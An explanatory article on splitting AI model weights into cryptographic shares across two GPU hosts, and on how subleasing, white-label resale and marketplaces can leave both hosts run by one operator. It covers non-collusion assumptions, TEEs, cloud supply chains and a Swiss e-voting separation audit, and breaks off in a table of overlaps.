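# How a model owner can tell whether two GPU hosts are run by the same operator

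## Why two hosting contracts may not mean two independent hosts

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. Companies that develop models often run them on rented GPUs, the processors that do most AI computation, and whoever administers a rented machine can usually read its memory. To protect the weights, the model owner can use cryptography to split them between two hosting companies, so that neither company alone holds anything usable.

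Splitting the weights between two companies protects them only if the companies are separate. Suppose the model owner signs contracts with two cloud brands, and both brands rent their machines from the same third company. A single team of administrators at that company can log in to both sets of machines, copy both halves of the weights and put them back together.

The host is the company that signs the contract with the model owner, and the operator is the company whose staff can administer or physically reach the machines. Often one company is both. When it isn't, two hosts may share an operator. This can happen without any dishonesty, since cloud companies rent GPU capacity from one another and some disclose it. Disclosure lets the owner spot a shared operator before splitting weights between the two hosts, but it doesn't protect weights that are already split between them.

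### How the split works

For example, a weight might have the value 37, stored as a whole number from 0 to 255. The owner draws a random number from the same range, say 201, and gives it to the first host. The owner gives the second host 92, because 201 and 92 add up to 37 in arithmetic modulo 256, which starts again at 0 after 255 (201 + 92 = 293, and 293 − 256 = 37). The numbers 201 and 92 are the shares of the weight.

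The first host learns nothing about the weight from 201, because every possible weight has exactly one second share that would produce it. If the weight were 200, for example, the second share would be 255. The second host likewise learns nothing from 92, which is as random as 201. *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (Talwar, Jina and colleagues, 2024) describes the same method for statistics from Apple devices, in which one server receives a random number r and the other receives the message minus r. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) uses the method for language models, with a larger power of two in place of 256.

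Servers can compute on shares without first combining them. To add two shared numbers, each server adds the shares it holds, and the two results are shares of the sum. To multiply them, the servers must also exchange data, which they mask so that the messages reveal neither number.

*Silent Guardians* (Li and Zhang, 2026) gives the general limit on this guarantee: the designer picks a number t, the shares on any t servers together reveal nothing about the secret, and the shares on t + 1 servers are enough to recover it. With two servers, t is 1, so Ma and colleagues prove their system secure against an attacker who controls at most one of them. Beyond that, security rests on the non-collusion assumption, which is that the parties holding the shares never pool them and that no single party controls them all. A "party" in such a proof is whoever can read the server's memory, regardless of whose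 name is on the hosting contract.

### Who can reach a share

A GPU hosting service has several layers, and different companies can run them.

| Layer | How people who control it could reach a share | Who may control it instead of the brand |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Technicians and guards can walk up to the server and tamper with it | A colocation company, which rents out space, power and network links |
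| Hardware | Whoever supplies or repairs the server can fit a device that reads memory traffic | Another cloud, or a leasing company's contractor |
| Remote-management controller, a small computer inside the server that works even when the main system is off | Its administrators can restart the server with software of their own choosing, or change its firmware, and wait for the share to load | Whoever maintains the hardware |
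| Hypervisor, the software that divides one server into several virtual machines | Its administrators can read a virtual machine's memory directly | The company that runs the servers |
| Scheduling software, which assigns jobs to servers | Its administrators can start a privileged program beside the customer's job, or read the files and keys that the job loads | The brand or its supplier |
| Customer portal | Its administrators may be able to reset the customer's login and enter as the customer | Normally nobody: this is the brand's own |

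A brand can own the website, the price list and the support desk while another company's staff hold every other kind of access. Reading memory through the hypervisor takes an ordinary command, whereas doing it from the server room takes equipment and some skill. *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust* (Liu, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between cloud companies, which control the hypervisor on each server, and colocation companies, which leave the software to their customers. A colocation company could still install hardware inside a customer's server to intercept data on the memory bus, the connection between processor and memory. Some hosts rent out whole servers with no hypervisor, which removes that route but not access through the management controller or the building.

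Disk encryption doesn't protect a share in use, because the share has to sit in memory. The usual defense is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area meant to keep the machine's administrator from reading what runs inside. The processor encrypts the area's memory and decrypts data only as it enters the chip. TEEs come with attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about its identity and the software it runs, which the model owner can check before sending a share.

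TEEs make it harder for an operator's staff to steal a model, but they are not secure enough for the model owner to ignore who the operator is. An operator has physical access to the machines and often controls the firmware. The design in *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) assumes an adversary who controls the hypervisor, the operating system and the network, but it leaves physical attacks and leaks through side channels, such as timing, to the maker of the underlying platform. Liu and colleagues point out that researchers have repeatedly broken TEEs, mostly through side channels. *SoK* (2025), a survey of confidential virtual machines in public clouds, adds that the cloud provider keeps significant control over attestation and over key components, including the virtual firmware.

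### Why researchers expect two clouds not to collude

Anyone who designs a two-server system has to explain why the servers would not combine their shares of the data. The most common answer is that the two operators are commercial rivals. *MORSE* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a scheme for computing on data split between two clouds, argues that a cloud that hands over its share gives a competitor proof that it leaked customer data. The competitor can then invoke privacy law against it and take its customers. Because both clouds face this risk, neither hands over its share first. *Pura* (2025), a face-recognition system, relies on the same reasoning.

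Liu and colleagues put more weight on reputation, because any evidence of misbehavior would probably hurt a large provider more than the stolen data is worth. They have in mind customers such as banks and hospitals. The argument is weaker for the weights of a leading AI model, which could be worth far more to a thief than one hospital's records.

A 2011 Microsoft paper by Kamara and colleagues, which *P²RAG* (2026) cites, lists several reasons why two parties might not collude. Collusion may be physically infeasible, too costly, illegal or against their business interests. Attackers who break into two systems independently may also have no way to coordinate.

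Li and Zhang offer a different defense. Their system evaluates decision trees, models that reach an answer through a series of comparisons, and its two servers never send each other a message. A model owner could put one half on Amazon's cloud and the other on Microsoft's. Neither company would need to know that the other was involved, and a company that doesn't know who holds the other half can't approach them to collude.

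This defense is hard to apply to language models, even when the clouds are real rivals. Servers that compute on shares of a language model generally exchange data constantly. In *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) put the traffic for SIGMA, one of the fastest such systems, at 12 to 19 gigabytes for each pass through a model of 7 to 13 billion parameters. Unless that traffic passes through a relay, each host can see where it goes.

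Rivalry between two hosting brands doesn't protect the model owner if the same operator runs the infrastructure beneath both. The pooling happens inside one company, so no competitor receives any evidence, and nobody who knows of the leak has a reason to call a regulator. The brands may well be bitter competitors who would gladly expose each other, but neither runs the layers where the copying takes place. Stealing the weights would still be illegal, but the law deters theft only to the extent that somebody is likely to notice it.

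Keeping the two brands ignorant of each other does not prevent collusion if one operator runs both, because that operator doesn't need another company's agreement. One administrator with access to both sets of machines could act without any decision by the company, and so could an intruder who has stolen that administrator's password. The argument that attackers cannot coordinate therefore fails too.

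A dishonest operator with thousands of servers may not know which two hold matching shares, especially if each hosting brand gives it only the brand's name and not the customer's. But two servers that exchange gigabytes of data for every token they produce stand out, and the operator can see that traffic because it runs the network.

### Where the servers physically run

The question of what infrastructure the two servers run on came up in 2022, in a group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's standards body, that was discussing how to measure advertising without exposing users. Some members favored TEEs, while others favored secure multi-party computation (MPC), a family of methods that includes computing on shares. A participant who posts as ekr had argued that a TEE in Amazon's cloud does not robustly protect against somebody with physical access, so users would have to trust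 Amazon.

Michael Kleber (2022) asked the group to hold MPC to the same standard: "where do we expect the MPC helpers are embodied in the physical world?" The helpers are the servers that hold the shares. Kleber also asked whether, if privacy requires two helpers that don't collude, they must run on two different cloud providers, and whether users must trust those providers not to collude as well. He was applying the non-collusion assumption to the companies that run the machines rather than the organizations that run the software, and a model owner needs it to hold for those companies.

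Earlier in the same thread, in *Why are multi-party computation solutions the only ones that should be considered?*, palenica (2022) asked why someone in a small country should believe two separate American corporations that promise not to collude, when the US government could secretly compel them to, or both might be careless and get hacked. If one operator ran both hosts, a single secret order or break-in would be enough to compromise both.

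In one proposed design, several coordinators each hold part of a decryption key. In *Should we include a mitigation for running coordinators across multiple cloud providers?*, eriktaubeneck (2022) warned that if all the coordinators run on one cloud, an attacker who controls that cloud and either the company using the system or its delegate can rebuild the whole key. In *Agenda Request*, ekr (2023) allowed that moving a TEE from Amazon's cloud to Google's would give "somewhat" more assurance against Amazon, provided Google promised not to collude. How much more depended on details that nobody had worked out.

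One large project had already answered Kleber's question in practice. In 2020 the nonprofit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG) joined Apple, Google and others to collect statistics on COVID-19 exposure warnings, with each phone splitting its report between two servers. In *Exposure Notifications Private Analytics*, Geoghegan (2022) explains that the non-collusion assumption means no single organization controls both servers. To prevent anyone from reassembling the reports, the engineers put one server on Amazon's cloud and the other on Google's. This complicated file transfers, since a program running at Amazon had to exchange credentials four times before it could fetch a file from Google. The system still handled over 22 billion device contributions in a little more than a year, according to a count cited by Talwar and colleagues.

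That answer works because Amazon and Google run their own machines. Kaviani, Tan and colleagues (2024), whose system *Flock* spreads secrets over several clouds, explicitly assume that a cloud's administrators can get into any account on it, while distinct clouds have their own data centers, hardware, networks and administrators. That separation is safe to assume for Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the clouds on which they evaluated *Flock*. Two GPU clouds may both be renting from a third, so the model owner has to find out whether they are separate.

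Liu and colleagues argue that two parties inside one cloud do not have distributed trust, because a malicious employee could look at both parties' memories and defeat the cryptography entirely. They add that customers who all trust one cloud could avoid the overhead of MPC by letting the cloud do the whole computation in a "clean room", a service for analyzing pooled data. They acknowledge that some companies accept the weaker arrangement, as do some academic systems, including one that Ostrovsky co-wrote. The customers in their example know they share a cloud, whereas an owner who rents from two brands with a hidden common operator is equally exposed without knowing it.

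Talwar and colleagues take a milder view, writing that splitting the servers between different parts of one organization still removes a single point of vulnerability and makes a breach easier to detect, although using separate organizations would strengthen the split significantly. The disagreement is mostly about who the attacker is. An outsider who breaks into one server gets only a useless share, even if the same operator runs both, but an engineer with access to both servers gets the weights. Liu and colleagues are therefore right when a model owner splits the weights out of distrust for hosting staff.

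### Whether anyone hosts frontier weights this way

No published research describes a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable models) running its models on secret-shared weights at two hosts. The overhead makes it unlikely that any does. Das and colleagues audited 62 research systems for running transformers, the type of network behind language models, under cryptographic protection. The largest model any of them ran under conventional protection had 13 billion parameters, a record set in 2024, while public models have passed a trillion.

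The same audit projects that a model of 70 billion parameters would need about 115 seconds to produce one token, or word fragment, with the fastest family of methods, compared with tens of milliseconds without protection. A 500-token reply would take about 16 hours, not counting the time needed to send the servers about 1.4 terabytes of key material beforehand. These are extrapolations from smaller models, but the gap to ordinary speed is three to five orders of magnitude, too large to be explained by any plausible error in the fit.

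Researchers have also mostly worked on a related problem. Ma and colleagues mainly want to hide the user's prompts, so they treat the weights as public unless stated otherwise. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sorts 120 studies of AI service security by six classes of adversary, none of which is a company that rents out machines and copies the weights from them.

No one appears to be using this scheme for frontier weights yet. That inference is based on its cost and the absence of published examples, so it can't exclude a private trial on a small model. Organizations already routinely split small secrets between them. Kaviani and colleagues list Signal, which splits backup keys, and Coinbase, which splits the keys to digital wallets. A model owner could also adopt part of the scheme today by storing a backup of the weights as two shares at two hosts and combining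 them only on its own machines. This takes twice the disk space and no cryptographic computation, but an operator running both hosts could combine the shares and read the backup just as easily as under the full scheme.

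## How GPU capacity is subleased and resold

A rented GPU often passes through several companies before it reaches the customer who uses it. Measured AI's *Neoclouds* describes a chain that starts with a landlord, often a former bitcoin miner that already owned land with a large power supply. The next company is a neocloud, a cloud company that mainly rents out GPUs for AI work. The neocloud may serve the final customer directly, or it may sublease its servers to another company that supplies them to its own customers.

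The market has far more brands than a model owner could investigate. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025), a survey by the research firm SemiAnalysis, tracked 209 sellers of GPU capacity. *Microsoft* (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, 2026), an article in a Greek business newspaper, cited a count of 323 neoclouds. The number of operators is probably smaller, because some sellers own no machines.

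### Large clouds that rent from neoclouds

Microsoft is the best-documented case of a hyperscaler, one of the few companies with very large general-purpose clouds, renting GPUs from smaller cloud companies called neoclouds. It was spending about $200 million a month this way by October 2024, according to *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024). It then signed long contracts, and by November 2025 it had committed more than $60 billion to neoclouds, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Neocloud Deals Cross $60 Billion in AI Spending Frenzy* (2025). The largest part, about $23 billion, went to the British company Nscale.

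The Nscale figure has since nearly doubled. The company filed to go public in 2026, and its filing lists Microsoft work orders worth up to $43.8 billion through December 2033, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft не воспользовалась опционом на расширение многомиллиардного договора аренды ИИ ЦОД Nscale*, a Russian summary of a Reuters story. Replacing the $23 billion with that figure would raise Microsoft's total to roughly $80 billion. This estimate is rough because the two Nscale figures may not count the same things and Microsoft has since dropped some projects.

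CoreWeave is the biggest neocloud, with 43 data centers at the end of 2025 and revenue of $5.1 billion that year, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. Microsoft accounted for 67% of that revenue, or about $3.4 billion, by Bakshi Finance's reading of the accounts.

Much larger sums appear in reports about data center leases, but these include leases of empty buildings, and a company that fills such a building with its own servers still operates them. By March 2026, the biggest cloud companies had committed more than $700 billion to future leases, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft, Meta Fuel $700 Billion Boom in Data Center Leases* (2026). Microsoft alone added over $200 billion of lease commitments in the year to November 2026, and its spokesperson said that only part of this was for neocloud capacity, according to 聯合新聞網's *微軟砸數百億美元捧紅新雲端 如今退出部分建案 轉向擴建自家資料中心*, a Taiwanese report of a Bloomberg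 investigation.

Several companies can be involved in supplying GPUs under one cloud brand, as Nscale's (2025) announcement of its Microsoft deal illustrates. About 104,000 GPUs were to go into a Texas site that Nscale leases from Ionic Digital, a bitcoin miner. Another 52,000 were for a campus in Narvik, Norway, owned by a joint venture between Nscale and the Norwegian firm Aker. Nscale planned 23,000 for its own campus at Loughton, near London, and 12,600 for the Start Campus data center in Sines, Portugal. A Microsoft customer whose job ran on one of these machines would depend on Microsoft, Nscale and, at some sites, a landlord or partner.

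Microsoft's arrangement with Nebius, an Amsterdam-based neocloud, involves a similar chain in New Jersey. ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* describes DataOne as building the data center, Nebius as DataOne's tenant, and Microsoft as Nebius's customer.

Who runs which parts of the server also varies. IREN, another former bitcoin miner, has a five-year, $9.7 billion contract to supply Microsoft from its campus in Childress, Texas. IREN is buying the GPUs and related equipment from Dell for about $5.8 billion, according to ABC Money's *IREN Microsoft AI deal clears first hurdle, shares jump 10%* (2026), and Microsoft formally accepted the first of four data centers in August 2026. Nanos and colleagues class this as wholesale bare metal, meaning whole servers with no hypervisor. Microsoft's administrators would then normally control the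 operating system, while IREN's technicians keep physical access. The contract determines who holds the passwords to the remote-management controllers.

CoreWeave tends to do more of the work itself. It says in its annual report that customers can concentrate on AI "while we operate the infrastructure". Its own software monitors the GPUs, network and storage, and starts repairs when a server looks likely to fail. The company also warns investors in the report that landlords control equipment such as generators and fuel tanks in some of its buildings.

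Nanos and colleagues point out that AI labs and neoclouds that install their own hardware in a former miner's data center can lock out the miner, who is their landlord. That leaves one fewer group of people who could reach a share.

### Which rented machines reach Microsoft's customers

If Microsoft used all this capacity for its own products, a model owner who rents from Azure, Microsoft's cloud, wouldn't need to worry about it. Some of it does seem to be for internal use. The Nebius deal gives Microsoft more than 100,000 GB300 chips for teams that build language models and a consumer assistant, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft inks $33 billion in deals with 'neoclouds' like Nebius, CoreWeave*. Moving those teams out frees room in Microsoft's own data centers that it can rent to customers. The sublease therefore makes it more likely that an Azure customer gets a machine Microsoft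 runs itself.

Nscale's capacity, by contrast, appears to be meant for Microsoft's customers. Its announcement said that the Loughton site would "power Microsoft Azure services", and a Microsoft executive described the whole project as infrastructure "for our customers". This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Azure services include Microsoft's own products and executives call almost everything they build a service to customers. Loughton can't show who would have used the capacity, because Microsoft pulled out of the site in October 2026 after delays pushed its power connection into the 2030s, according to Mehraj's *Microsoft tightens oversight of neocloud data center projects, Bloomberg News reports*. The contracts for Norway and Portugal remain active.

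Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors in October 2026 that some GPU contracts had slipped to the first half of 2027 and that this was affecting Azure's growth, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. The delay would slow Azure whether Microsoft had meant to rent the machines to customers or give them to internal teams, who then had to stay on machines that customers could have used.

The allocation can also change. Hood chairs a weekly meeting that reviews when new capacity will come online, who is supplying it and which department will get it, according to 聯合新聞網. So a model owner who learns that a neocloud serves only Microsoft's internal teams this year can't rely on that for the length of a contract. A commitment from Microsoft about the particular machines that hold the share would be more useful.

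### CoreWeave, Google and OpenAI

In June 2025, Reuters reported in *CoreWeave to offer compute capacity in Google's new cloud deal with OpenAI* that CoreWeave would supply GPUs to Google's cloud division, a competitor, which would sell that capacity to OpenAI. Google would also supply some of its own machines. Reuters relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, and all three companies declined to comment.

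OpenAI was already a direct customer of CoreWeave. It had signed a five-year contract worth $11.9 billion in March 2025, taken $350 million of CoreWeave's shares, and added an agreement worth up to $4 billion in May. Another $6.5 billion in September brought the total to $22.4 billion, according to CoreWeave's third-quarter results.

Microsoft supplied OpenAI too, and it was CoreWeave's largest customer, with 62% of revenue in 2024. OpenAI therefore had three possible routes to machines that CoreWeave runs:

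1. OpenAI rents from CoreWeave. Both companies confirm this.
2. OpenAI rents from Google Cloud, which rents from CoreWeave. This is the route that Reuters reported.
3. OpenAI rents from Microsoft, which rents from CoreWeave. Each half of this route is well documented, but whether a given CoreWeave machine served OpenAI through Microsoft is a matter of inference.

OpenAI's use of CoreWeave is evidence for the third route. The Star's *OpenAI lists Google as cloud partner amid growing demand for computing capacity* (2025) reports that Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive supplier of data center infrastructure until January 2025. OpenAI signed its first large direct contract with CoreWeave in March 2025. Semafor's *Microsoft chose not to exercise $12 billion Coreweave option* (2025) reports that in the same month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called CoreWeave "one of our earliest and largest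 compute partners" and said its machines had helped create some of OpenAI's best-known models. If both reports are accurate, the earlier work must have reached CoreWeave mostly through Microsoft.

Capacity can move easily between these routes. Semafor reported that Microsoft did not use an option to buy nearly $12 billion of additional capacity from CoreWeave, and OpenAI took the contract instead. CoreWeave would have run the machines in either case.

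Suppose a model owner in OpenAI's position put one share of its weights at Google Cloud and the other at CoreWeave. Both shares could end up on CoreWeave's machines. The same could happen with Google Cloud and Microsoft, even though they are independent rivals and neither contract would mention CoreWeave prominently. In each case this is only a possibility, because Google and Microsoft also run large numbers of their own servers.

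Later disclosures confirmed some of the links. In July 2025 OpenAI added Google to its public list of suppliers. The list shows Microsoft, CoreWeave, Oracle and Google Cloud as separate providers of cloud infrastructure, with the countries where each processes data. The list can't confirm the route through Google, because CoreWeave would be on it anyway as a direct supplier.

In its results for the second quarter of 2025, CoreWeave mentioned an unnamed new hyperscaler customer that "signed and expanded in the quarter". This could be Google, though Reuters dated Google's signing to the first quarter. In February 2026 CoreWeave reported more business with "both existing hyperscaler cloud customers", so there were two. Microsoft is almost certainly one, and Google is the obvious candidate for the other. Neither announcement connects the second customer's machines to OpenAI, and that part of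 the June 2025 report remains unconfirmed.

Reuters described subcontracting. Nothing indicates that anyone deceived OpenAI, which knew CoreWeave well as a shareholder and direct customer, or that OpenAI had split any weights between these companies. The case matters for model owners because it is ordinary. CoreWeave says nine of the ten leading AI model providers use its platform, according to Technology Magazine's *CoreWeave Becomes the Backbone for Leading AI Developers*. In its annual report, CoreWeave lists hyperscalers as competitors and notes that several are also customers. A developer that rents from CoreWeave and wants a second, independent host will find that some of the most obvious choices rent from CoreWeave too.

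### Selling GPUs under a new brand

Google and Microsoft have data centers, but a company can sell GPU capacity under its own name without owning any servers. It can buy everything it needs to do so from one supplier.

One such supplier is hosted·ai, which sells a "neocloud in a box" to service providers, such as web hosts, that want to offer GPUs. The product includes software for managing GPUs, a customer portal and access to a wholesale marketplace called GPU Mesh. A service provider picks locations on the marketplace and sets its own retail prices. According to hosted·ai, the provider pays the wholesale price only when one of its customers uses a GPU. The hardware belongs to other companies, which hosted·ai calls partners.

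The final customer sees none of this. The portal carries the service provider's logo and runs on its web domain, and the support contacts are the provider's staff. According to hosted·ai's *White-label GPU cloud* (2026), end customers don't see the company's name unless the provider chooses to mention it. The company expects a new brand to go from installing the platform to its first paying customer in two to four weeks.

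The same page makes the business case with numbers that hosted·ai, which has a product to sell, calls illustrative. A provider that resells Amazon's GPUs might buy an hour for $6.88 and sell it for $7.50, a margin of 62 cents. Under its own brand, it might pay $1.50 for an hour on a physical GPU and sell that hour five times over at $2.50 each, for $12.50 in total. The second example depends on overcommitment, in which several customers share one GPU on the assumption that they won't all need it at once. The software allows two to ten virtual GPUs for each physical one. A model owner who rents a share of a GPU may therefore have strangers' jobs running on the same chip, in addition to whatever access the operator has.

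Two brands can easily end up with the same operator in this system. If both pick the same location on GPU Mesh, a customer who rents from each gets machines run by one company, though the two portals may look nothing alike and the resellers may not know about each other. The hardware owner can also sell directly under its own name while it supplies the marketplace, which hosted·ai advertises as a benefit. A model owner might then choose the hardware owner as one host and one of its resellers as the other.

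If hosted·ai's engineers can log in to the GPU servers that run its platform, they could reach both shares even when the two brands use different hardware partners. A provider that runs the platform without outside help would avoid this risk, so the owner has to ask which kind of support the provider has bought.

Some white-label sales involve much larger companies. The research firm Sacra says Nscale's alliance with the Singapore telecom company Singtel in effect turns telecom operators into sales channels for Nscale. Sacra also says the software company Open Innovation AI builds Nscale's GPUs into its product "behind the scenes", with a target of 30,000 GPUs for large Middle Eastern businesses over three years. A business that buys the software may know only the software company's name.

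### Brokers, platforms and marketplaces

Patel and Nishball put sellers that own no GPUs in a separate category and divide them by how much help they give. On an aggregator, GPU owners list machines and customers choose among them, as on Amazon's marketplace. A platform does more for owners who have money but no experience running GPUs. It may help them buy the hardware, set up the cluster and find customers. A broker takes a cut of the rent, as an estate agent does, and the final customer may never see that cut.

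These differences affect who the common operator might be. On a simple marketplace, the GPU owner usually runs the machine, so two listings share an operator only when they have the same owner. A platform that sets up and maintains clusters for many owners could have administrators with access to all of them. A model owner might then rent from two unrelated GPU owners in separate buildings and still have one team able to log in to both clusters. Some neoclouds also hire outside help with daily operations. Anthony (2026), in *Managed services support keeps neocloud GPU capacity healthy*, reports that Alpha Compute relies on outside support to keep its GPU clusters healthy once they are running. Ownership records wouldn't show whether two neoclouds had hired the same support firm.

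chrisgmartin's *The cast* lists Vast.ai and TensorDock, at the small end of the market, as marketplaces used mainly by hobbyists, students, researchers and small teams. Customers told Nanos and colleagues that renting a single machine on certain marketplaces felt like "Russian Roulette", because drivers, disks or network links might not work. Those complaints were about reliability, but renters also can't be sure who runs the machine. A small operator may be one person with full control of the software and physical access to the server. The next rental through the same site may come from somebody else, or from the same person under another account name.

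One marketplace can also list offers that come through another. Nanos and colleagues looked at Brev, a site Nvidia bought in 2024, where customers can rent GPUs from clouds such as Verda, formerly DataCrunch. The offers seemed to reach Brev through a third company, Shadeform, whose software connects many clouds. A single purchase might involve Nvidia's website, Shadeform's software and Verda's servers. Nvidia promised tens of thousands of GPUs from partner clouds on its larger marketplace, DGX Cloud Lepton. When the SemiAnalysis team tried it in 2025, they found no partner clouds on offer and had to connect machines they had rented elsewhere.

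### Channel partners

Large businesses often buy computers through resellers, called channel partners, that also advise them and install the equipment. Neoclouds have started to use the same resellers. Chris Campbell of World Wide Technology, one of the largest, gave the trade magazine CRN the example of a customer that rents 1,000 GPUs for a year at $5 an hour each. The customer would pay about $45 million, and a 5% share would earn his company a couple of million dollars. *As Neocloud GPU Demand Surges, Partners Are Winning AI Deals* (Haranas and Martin, 2026) also describes a longer chain, in which Nebius has set aside GPUs for TD Synnex, a distributor whose partners can offer them to clients.

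The reseller in such a deal normally has no reason to hide the neocloud, since the neocloud's reputation helps to sell the service. This case is therefore the easiest to check, because a customer who asks will probably be told who runs the machines. Campbell describes the service as managed "up through the Kubernetes layer", the software that schedules jobs. Nebius would then have every kind of access to the machines, and the reseller would need none. A model owner who uses two resellers gets no separation if both sell Nebius's service.

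### Why cloud companies rent from one another

Companies sublease and resell GPU capacity mainly because GPUs are scarce. A Nebius executive told Haranas and Martin that four or five customers are waiting for each cluster the company brings online. CoreWeave's chief executive described its capacity as sold out in August 2026, when it had $104 billion in unfilled orders, according to Gerut (2026) in *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites 'sold out' capacity*. Even Microsoft, which has one of the world's largest data center networks, has had to borrow GPUs from competitors. Its executive vice president Mat McBride told a conference in June 2026 that it did so reluctantly because demand was so strong, 聯合新聞網 reports.

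In Computer Weekly's *Do neoclouds mean a world where anything is possible?*, a data center executive says a hyperscaler may take years to decide on a new GPU cluster, while a neocloud is ready to move in six months or less. Computer Weekly's *Gartner*, an analysis by the research firm, describes neoclouds as extra capacity that hyperscalers can rent when demand jumps or chips run short.

Financing helps explain why a big company so often stands between a neocloud and the AI company that uses its machines. CoreWeave pays for most of its equipment with loans backed by take-or-pay contracts, under which the customer must pay whether or not it uses the machines, so lenders look at who has promised to pay. Industry insiders told Reuters that having Google as a customer would help CoreWeave borrow on better terms. Nayar writes in *Microsoft Reportedly Steps Back From Renewing Data Center Contract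 With Nvidia-Backed Nscale* that Nscale's other customers, such as the AI company Anthropic, often lack Microsoft's proven credit. A neocloud may therefore prefer to sell to a hyperscaler that resells to an AI company, even when it could sell to the AI company directly. Large customers also sometimes pay in advance. Microsoft's 20% prepayment to IREN comes to about $1.9 billion.

Nvidia now also reassures lenders by guaranteeing some neoclouds a minimum income from their GPUs and taking a share of revenue above a threshold, according to NDTV Profit's *Explained*. This gives Nvidia a financial interest in several competing hosts. It doesn't by itself give Nvidia's staff access to the hosts' servers, so it isn't evidence that they share an operator.

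Companies also keep quiet about these deals for commercial reasons. Ludlow (2025) reported in *OpenAI expands CoreWeave tie-up with new $4 billion cloud deal* that CoreWeave told investors in May 2025 about a new $4 billion contract with an "enterprise AI company" and identified OpenAI only in a filing the next day. The Australian neocloud Sharon AI has a $1.32 billion contract with an AI lab that it hasn't named. These suppliers were protecting their customers' names, while resellers want to protect the names of their suppliers. hosted·ai warns that customers who can see Amazon or Microsoft behind a service may eventually go there directly.

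These arrangements may not last. Arkady Volozh, who runs Nebius, has called sales to companies like Microsoft and Meta temporary, because they outsource only while they can't keep up with demand. By November 2026 Microsoft was cutting back its list of neocloud suppliers and hadn't decided which to keep, but Google and Anthropic were buying more from neoclouds. Gartner estimates that four in five neoclouds will have merged or closed by the end of 2030, according to 聯合新聞網. A model owner could choose two separate hosts that later stop being separate, because one buys the other or moves its customers to another company's machines.

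### Disclosed, undisclosed and concealed operators

An operator is disclosed if the host names it where customers can find it. Cloudflare, which runs a large network for websites, names suppliers for Workers AI, its service for running AI models. Its published list includes CoreWeave for the United States and Nebius for England (Cloudflare, 2025). A model owner considering both Cloudflare and CoreWeave could learn from the list in a few minutes that the two may share an operator. Such lists can be incomplete, because a host may name its direct supplier but not that supplier's own supplier.

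An operator is undisclosed if the host doesn't mention it. The clearest evidence that this happens comes from Nanos and colleagues, who looked up the registered owner of each test machine's internet address. In "numerous" tests of smaller providers, the address belonged to Oracle, CoreWeave or Amazon. Nanos and colleagues present the check as a way to expose resellers and say the results cast doubt on some providers' marketing. They don't name those providers or give a count, so their survey can't show how common the practice is. An address is also imperfect evidence of who runs a machine, since a company can lease addresses or network service from another.

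A host goes further and conceals its operator if it gives a false answer when the customer asks, forges a document, or alters what the customer can measure so that the machine appears to belong to someone else. The resellers in the SemiAnalysis survey did none of these things, as far as the survey shows, and they left the real owner's name in a searchable public register.

None of the filings, surveys and news reports cited here documents a GPU host that actively concealed its operator from a customer. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because few customers have had a reason to look and successful concealment would leave no public record. For now, a model owner is much more likely to meet a host that never thought to mention its supplier than one that lies about it, and many hosts that never thought to mention it would name the supplier if asked directly in writing.

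The table compares the usual division of roles in each arrangement. Individual contracts can differ.

| Arrangement | Who owns the GPUs | Who administers them | Who can enter the building | What the customer sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud renting from a neocloud, such as Microsoft from Nscale | Usually the neocloud | The large cloud, the neocloud or both, depending on the contract | The neocloud's technicians, and often a landlord's staff | The large cloud's brand |
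| Resale to a named customer, such as the reported deal between CoreWeave, Google and OpenAI | The neocloud for the resold part, the reseller for any machines of its own | Probably the neocloud for the hardware; the reseller may add its own software | The neocloud's technicians and possibly its landlord's staff | The reseller's contract, with or without the neocloud's name |
| White-label portal fed by a wholesale marketplace, such as GPU Mesh | A hardware partner on the marketplace | The hardware partner, possibly with help from the software supplier | The hardware partner and its landlord | The seller's logo, web domain, prices and support staff |
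| Marketplace of small operators, such as Vast.ai | Many separate companies and individuals | Usually each owner, sometimes the platform | The owner, and anyone who shares the premises | The marketplace's brand and a listing that may say little about the owner |
| Channel partner, such as a reseller of Nebius | The neocloud or its financing company | The neocloud | The neocloud's technicians and possibly its landlord's staff | The reseller's invoice, usually with the neocloud's name |

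## Deciding what must be separate

Two hosts always have something in common. Both probably use Nvidia's GPUs, and they may also share a landlord or an investor. The model owner should decide which overlaps would rule out a pair of hosts before checking them. Otherwise the owner can easily explain away whatever turns up, especially once the contracts are nearly signed.

Swiss electronic voting has such a separation test, and the system failed it in 2025. Swiss Post, which runs the system, divides sensitive work among four servers called control components. A Federal Chancellery ordinance (2022) requires votes to stay secret even if only one of the four works correctly. The ordinance bases this on the components' "diverse design" and the independence of their operation and supervision, but these criteria are too vague to check. A more detailed rule, which is much easier to check, bars anyone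 with physical or logical access to one control component from having access to any other.

*Examination of the Swiss Internet voting system* (Adamiste, 2025) describes an audit that relied mostly on documents and interviews. But when the examiners visited one of the data centers, they found that all six members of the team could reach all four components. Swiss Post then gave each component its own rack with a unique lock and put the keys in separate safes.

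The same rule requires the components' hardware, operating systems and monitoring to be "as distinct as possible". The examiners recorded no failure to meet this requirement, but it would be hard to fail, because Swiss Post could argue that greater variety wasn't possible.

### Which overlaps expose both shares

The most important overlap is in privileged staff, the people whose system or physical access would let them read a share while it is in use. Other overlaps are less clear-cut.

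| What the hosts share | Could it expose both shares? | What the model owner should do |
|---|---|---|
| Administrators, including contractors | Yes, with ordinary commands | Reject the pair |
| People who can reach the machines | Yes, with equipment and time at the rack | Reject the pair |
| Management software | Yes, if its supplier can log in to both hosts or install updates at both | Reject the pair unless each host controls logins and updates |
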